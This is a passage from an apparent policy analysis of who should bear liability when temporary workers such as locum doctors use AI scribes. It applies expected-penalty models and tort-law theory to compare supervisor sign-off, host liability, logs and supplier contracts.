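Checking costs either worker £10. The permanent worker checks because it avoids an expected loss of £36, but the temporary worker doesn't because it would avoid an expected loss of only £6.

Whether that matters depends on the harm. If an uncaught error costs a patient £5,000 on average, each £10 check prevents £50 of expected harm. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) judges liability rules by whether they minimise the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. By that standard, both workers should check.

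Closing any single gap would raise the expected penalty only enough to barely cover the cost of the check. The penalty would rise from £6 to £10 if people discovered temporary workers' errors as often as permanent workers' errors, to £12 if only attribution were fixed, and to £10.80 if only reach were fixed. Because the terms are multiplied together, a worker whose private chatbot leaves no trace faces almost no expected penalty, however severe the official sanction.

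More accurate software also weakens the incentive to check. If catchable errors fell to one in 500, the permanent worker's expected penalty would drop to £7.20, less than the £10 cost of a check, and neither worker would check. The check would then prevent only £10 of harm, so skipping it would do little damage unless the rarer errors were also more serious.

### What the model leaves out

Most professionals don't decide whether to check their work by weighing the expected penalty. Doctors read letters before signing them mainly because a wrong letter can hurt someone, and few would stop on learning that the expected penalty was only £6. The model doesn't predict what any particular locum will do, but it shows how much checking depends on professional ethics when sanctions are weak.

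People also respond to the penalty they expect, which may be far from the true one. Many locums in the English interview study expected to be scapegoated. In the example, a locum who believes the hospital will trace every error it discovers, and that a sanction would end a career worth £100,000, faces an expected penalty of £300 per letter. That locum needs no further threat and may already be practising defensively. Shavell shows that this can be rational. If courts sometimes misjudge how careful someone was, people take more care than is worthwhile because the extra care protects them against the court's mistake.

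The time a check takes also varies. A locum who has never met the patient, or cannot open the full record, may need 15 minutes where a permanent doctor needs five. Checking is harder when software carries out a long task by itself. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives and monitoring may work poorly on AI systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Someone who gives such a system an afternoon's referrals can't supervise it by quickly reading the results at the end.

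Nobody appears to have measured *d*, *a* or *r* for AI errors by temporary staff. The safety investigators found that English hospitals often left temporary workers out of inquiries, which suggests that reach is poor, but those inquiries were meant to learn from incidents, not to punish anyone.

### Why liability may belong with the host

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish two ways liability fails to make people careful. A "disappearing defendant" never gets to court, while a "judgment-proof" one does but cannot pay. In the model, the first problem means a low *d*, *a* or *r*, and the second caps *S*.

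The usual remedy for disappearing defendants is to charge more to those who are caught. Shavell explains that if only one wrongdoer in four pays, quadrupling the damages restores the incentive. The temporary worker in the example would need a sanction of £60,000 to face the same expected penalty as the permanent worker, £36. But a worker with £15,000 in savings and no insurance can lose at most £15,000, which reduces the expected penalty to £9, so they still have no reason to check.

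*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) sets out formally how liability deters less when people cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. The effect is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because people can avoid negligence liability altogether by taking care. A moderately well-off professional may therefore take full care even if they could not pay for all the harm. The threat of losing a licence also deters people who have no savings, if they need the licence to do the job.

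Compulsory insurance would get victims paid, but it may not make anyone more careful, because an insured worker has less to lose. Shavell finds that insurance preserves the incentive to be careful only when the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium. An insurer can't normally tell whether a locum reads each AI draft.

His other main remedy is to extend liability to a second party. This reduces risk to the extent that the second party has money at stake and can influence the person who creates the danger. In *Liability for Accidents* he adds that the second party often understands the risk better, and that a victim can claim without proving which employee was responsible. The last point helps patients who know the hospital's name but not the locum's.

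A hospital is well suited to bear liability when temporary staff use an AI scribe, because it has money, chooses the scribe, sets the workload and can insist on training. The staffing agency has less control. It decides whom to place again, but it never sees the letters the scribe drafts. It makes sense to hold the agency liable for what it controls, such as checking qualifications and passing on concerns. If a family hires a carer through a large agency, the agency has most of the money and expertise, so it may be the better party to hold liable for the carer's mistakes too. A consultancy employs its own team and has both the money and the control.

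If the host hospital is liable, a state scheme that pays every claim could weaken its incentive to prevent harm. In maternity care, NHS Resolution already addresses this by refunding part of a trust's contribution if the trust completes ten safety actions. It could offer a similar refund for safety actions on AI scribes.

Shavell also lists extra litigation as a drawback, along with the effort organisations put into working out what they could be liable for before they sign a contract. He adds that a host that expects to pay for a worker's mistakes may pay that worker less, which leaves the worker with even less to lose.

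### Who can prevent harm, and who can repair it?

A rival approach assigns responsibility according to what each party could do about the harm. Its best-known version, from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, places responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply. Shavell points out that this assumes one party acting alone could have prevented it. That assumption seldom fits AI scribes, because the supplier can improve the software, the hospital can train staff, and the doctor can read the draft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can reduce a risk, any party not exposed to liability is likely to invest too little in reducing it.

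*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm from AI. The next table applies them to a discharge letter in which a scribe omitted an allergy.

| Response | What it means | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Stop the harm | The hospital, by suspending the scribe |
| Repair | Put things back as they were | The hospital, by correcting the record and warning the GP |
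| Reparation | Compensate the patient | The hospital or its insurer, and perhaps the supplier |
| Prevention | Stop it happening again | The supplier, the hospital and whoever signs the next letter |

A locum who has moved on can do almost none of this, because they no longer have access to the record and can prevent a repeat only in their own later work. Under this test most of the duties fall on the host, as they do under Shavell's, but the supplier has a much larger role because it can correct the fault for every hospital at once, even though it has no control over the locum.

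Other tests give more weight to choices and knowledge. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, would consider each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) assigns responsibility to the layer where someone made the relevant deliberate choice, so developers answer for training, deployers for how they set up the system, and users for their instructions and any warnings they ignored.

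These tests give the most conflicting results when a locum uses a private chatbot. Judged by intention, most of the responsibility belongs to the locum, who chose the tool and wrote the prompt. But only the hospital can correct its records and warn the patient. It would be reasonable to require whoever can repair the harm to act and pay first, and to divide the cost by fault later, so that the patient doesn't have to wait for the parties to settle their dispute.

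### Five designs

The designs below change different terms in the model. The penalties use the same invented figures as before, starting from the temporary worker's £6.

| Design | What changes | Expected penalty | Main cost | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named permanent supervisor signs | *a* rises to 1, *r* to 0.9 | £27, for the supervisor | The supervisor's time | Yes, in courts; finance has a variant |
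| The host is liable, whoever held the tool | *a* and *r* rise to 1 | £30, for the host | Claims over tools it had banned | Partly, for NHS patients |
| A placement record of tools, training and authority | *a* rises to 0.6; *e* may fall | £9 or less, for the worker | Paperwork for each placement | Only in pieces |
| The host keeps logs after departure | *a* rises to 0.8 | £12, for the worker | Privacy and storage | In some courts; wider rules not yet in force |
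| Incident reports follow the worker | *r* rises to 0.9 | £10.80, for the worker | Damage from false reports | Yes, but not specifically for AI |

Responsibility could be assigned to a supervisor who signs the work. American courts have shown with Rule 11 that a signature makes one person easy to find and penalise. In Shavell's example, an architect must certify that a hotel would survive an earthquake, and can stop it from opening by refusing to sign. A supervisor needs the same power to refuse, and enough time to use it. If three locums produce 20 letters each, checking every letter for five minutes takes the supervisor five hours, and the supervisor will eventually stop reading them.

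Finance has a more workable version. Reed and colleagues describe the British regime under which senior managers share personal responsibility with their firm for meeting the regulator's requirements. A hospital could similarly name one consultant to answer for how temporary staff on a ward use AI. The consultant would read a sample of their letters, act on reported errors and make sure the staff had training, though each locum would still sign their own letters.

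The host organisation could be made liable for harm caused by a temporary worker's use of AI. NHS patients largely have this protection already, because the hospital's duty to them is non-delegable. A wider rule could cover jobseekers, benefit claimants and others who lack it. The rule would also have to apply when the worker used a private tool, since otherwise a host could avoid liability by banning chatbots and not enforcing the ban. This would sometimes be unfair to a host that did enforce its ban. Such a host could recover its costs from the worker, although a worker with £15,000 in savings could not repay much.

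The host and the worker could complete a one-page placement record on the first day. It would list the AI tools and versions the worker may use, the worker's training, the documents they may sign alone, and whom to call if a tool goes wrong. If completing it takes £20 of staff time and the worker writes 20 letters that day, it costs £1 per letter. The deterrent effect is small. The main benefits are that the host has to notice an untrained worker before the shift starts, and that a worker whom nobody trained is protected. The record could easily become a box-ticking exercise, so the person who shows the worker the tool should complete it rather than a distant office.

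**Logs** can show years later whether a locum changed the AI scribe's draft, provided the hospital keeps the draft, the signed version and the time between them. The penalty in the table was calculated as if logs help only with attribution. If the hospital also audited a sample and so raised *d* to 0.5, the expected penalty would reach £20. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems has not taken effect. From January 2027, Colorado will require deployers to keep records of automated decisions, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The main weakness of logs is that a host can't log a chatbot on a worker's own phone.

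Reports about a worker can follow them to the next job, as they do under the American data bank for doctors and England's reference rule for agency social workers, though neither was designed for AI. A report about an AI error should name the tool as well as the person, because the next host may use the same tool. It should also separate fact from suspicion, as Liverpool's reference for Mr Jackson did, and include the worker's own account. If nobody is waiting for the report, hosts will probably neglect it, as they neglected the exit forms for locum doctors.

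Combining the last two designs would raise the worker's expected penalty to £21.60, well above what is needed to make checking worthwhile. Of the five designs, only host liability also guarantees the patient someone to claim from.

### Would supervisors become the new scapegoats?

Temporary workers who sign off on a decision could be held responsible for everything that software and people they never met had done beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the human who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the faulty component is not.

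An experiment suggests that people do shift blame in this way. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American adults to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases in which generative AI had contributed to an accident, such as data loss or a harmful weight-loss plan. The jurors first divided fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% blamed the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

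Much of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user rather than the company. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, and that range is too wide to support a precise claim. The participants also took part online, and none of the cases was designed to test temporary staff or supervisors who sign for others. But a locum using an AI scribe is in the user's position, so the result is a reason to be cautious about letting juries divide damages by percentage.

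To protect supervisors, the host organization should pay the damages, and supervisors should face discipline only for errors that a reasonable check would have caught in the time available. If a supervisor reports that the workload makes checking impossible, responsibility should pass to whoever set the workload.

### Would logs become surveillance?

A log that records whether a locum read a letter also records how fast the locum works and how often they changed the draft. A manager could use it to decide whom to book again. Workers who fear this may switch to private chatbots, which would make it harder than before to tell who did what.

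Hosts also have reasons to dislike logs. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring produces evidence against the organisation that does it, while one that monitors very little can plausibly say it didn't know. They write that organisations "will naturally prefer ignorance" if they would learn of a problem too late to prevent harm but in time to be held responsible. A voluntary scheme would therefore mainly attract the hosts that need it least.

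The law could require logs but limit their use. A host might open them only after an incident or for a random audit, and keep them only until the deadline for patients to sue. Workers should be able to get a copy of their own logs after they leave. A locum accused of ignoring an allergy could then show that the AI scribe had never included it in the draft. This would help the locum answer a charge of inventing or deleting something, but not one of failing to notice an omission.

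### Would hosts stop hiring temporary staff?

Some organisations would hire fewer temporary and contracted staff if they had to pay for the harm those staff caused. Making people pay for the harm an activity causes normally reduces the activity, and economists regard that as a benefit if the harm outweighed the gain. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that financial requirements can exclude people with few assets from activities they ought to engage in. A rule that every freelancer must carry £5 million of cover might remove many competent freelancers along with the careless ones.

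Host liability discourages temporary hiring less, because it applies to permanent staff as well. A hospital has to get letters checked whoever writes them, so only the extra induction and record-keeping make temporary staff more expensive relative to permanent staff. NHS trusts have long been liable for locums' negligence and still spend billions on temporary staff. This makes a collapse in hiring unlikely, though it isn't conclusive, because a state scheme spreads the cost of claims.

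Hosts would more likely respond by forbidding temporary staff to use AI. A ban would make sense for a one-day placement, but for a locum who stays six months it would waste a useful tool and probably encourage secret use.

### Would developers escape?

All five designs focus on the worker and the host, so the companies that make the software might have little reason to improve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users.

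Hopkins and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented hospital. A company updates its speech-to-text model, which improves overall but now mishears a few medical terms from doctors with certain accents. The errors enter patients' records. A second company's software reads those records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and starts missing high-risk patients. The hospital blames the sepsis software, whose maker may not know the speech company exists. A locum with one of those accents could easily be blamed for careless dictation.

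Finding the company to hold responsible is also hard. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map the links between about 9,700 organisations. They consider such a map a necessary step towards accountability, but it leaves out private deals. A hospital that wants to know whose model its AI scribe uses may still have to ask the supplier, whose terms may disclaim responsibility.

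New York City has tried putting every duty on the host. Since July 2023, employers that use automated hiring tools have had to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Vendors have no duties and can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) report in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that only 5% of employers posted the required reports. They argue that employers are legally responsible for tools they cannot inspect. The low figure may also reflect weak enforcement, or some employers deciding that the law didn't cover them, but it still counts against regulating the host alone.

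From January 2027, Colorado courts hearing discrimination claims under state law will divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. 葉 reports that developers share liability only when the deployer used the tool as intended. A temporary worker who uses it in an unintended way could therefore free the developer from liability. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October, when Crenshaw (2026) used the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to ask for at least another year to comply.

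Dividing fault can also leave the victim without full compensation. Suppose an American court finds a freelancer 50% responsible for a $100,000 loss, the host 30% and the developer 20%, and the freelancer has no money. If each pays only its own share, the victim receives $50,000. Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception that would let the victim collect the full amount from anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The host would often have to pay, but it would then have good reason to pursue the developer.

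Contracts may make developers accountable sooner than courts will. British financial firms that outsource important functions must ensure that the supplier discloses problems, cooperates with the regulator and allows access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering terms written for financial firms. NHS England could likewise tell trusts to buy AI scribes only from companies that promise to report faults, preserve old versions for testing and share the cost of claims. Suppliers would find it hard to refuse these terms to the whole health service, though a single hospital would struggle to negotiate them.
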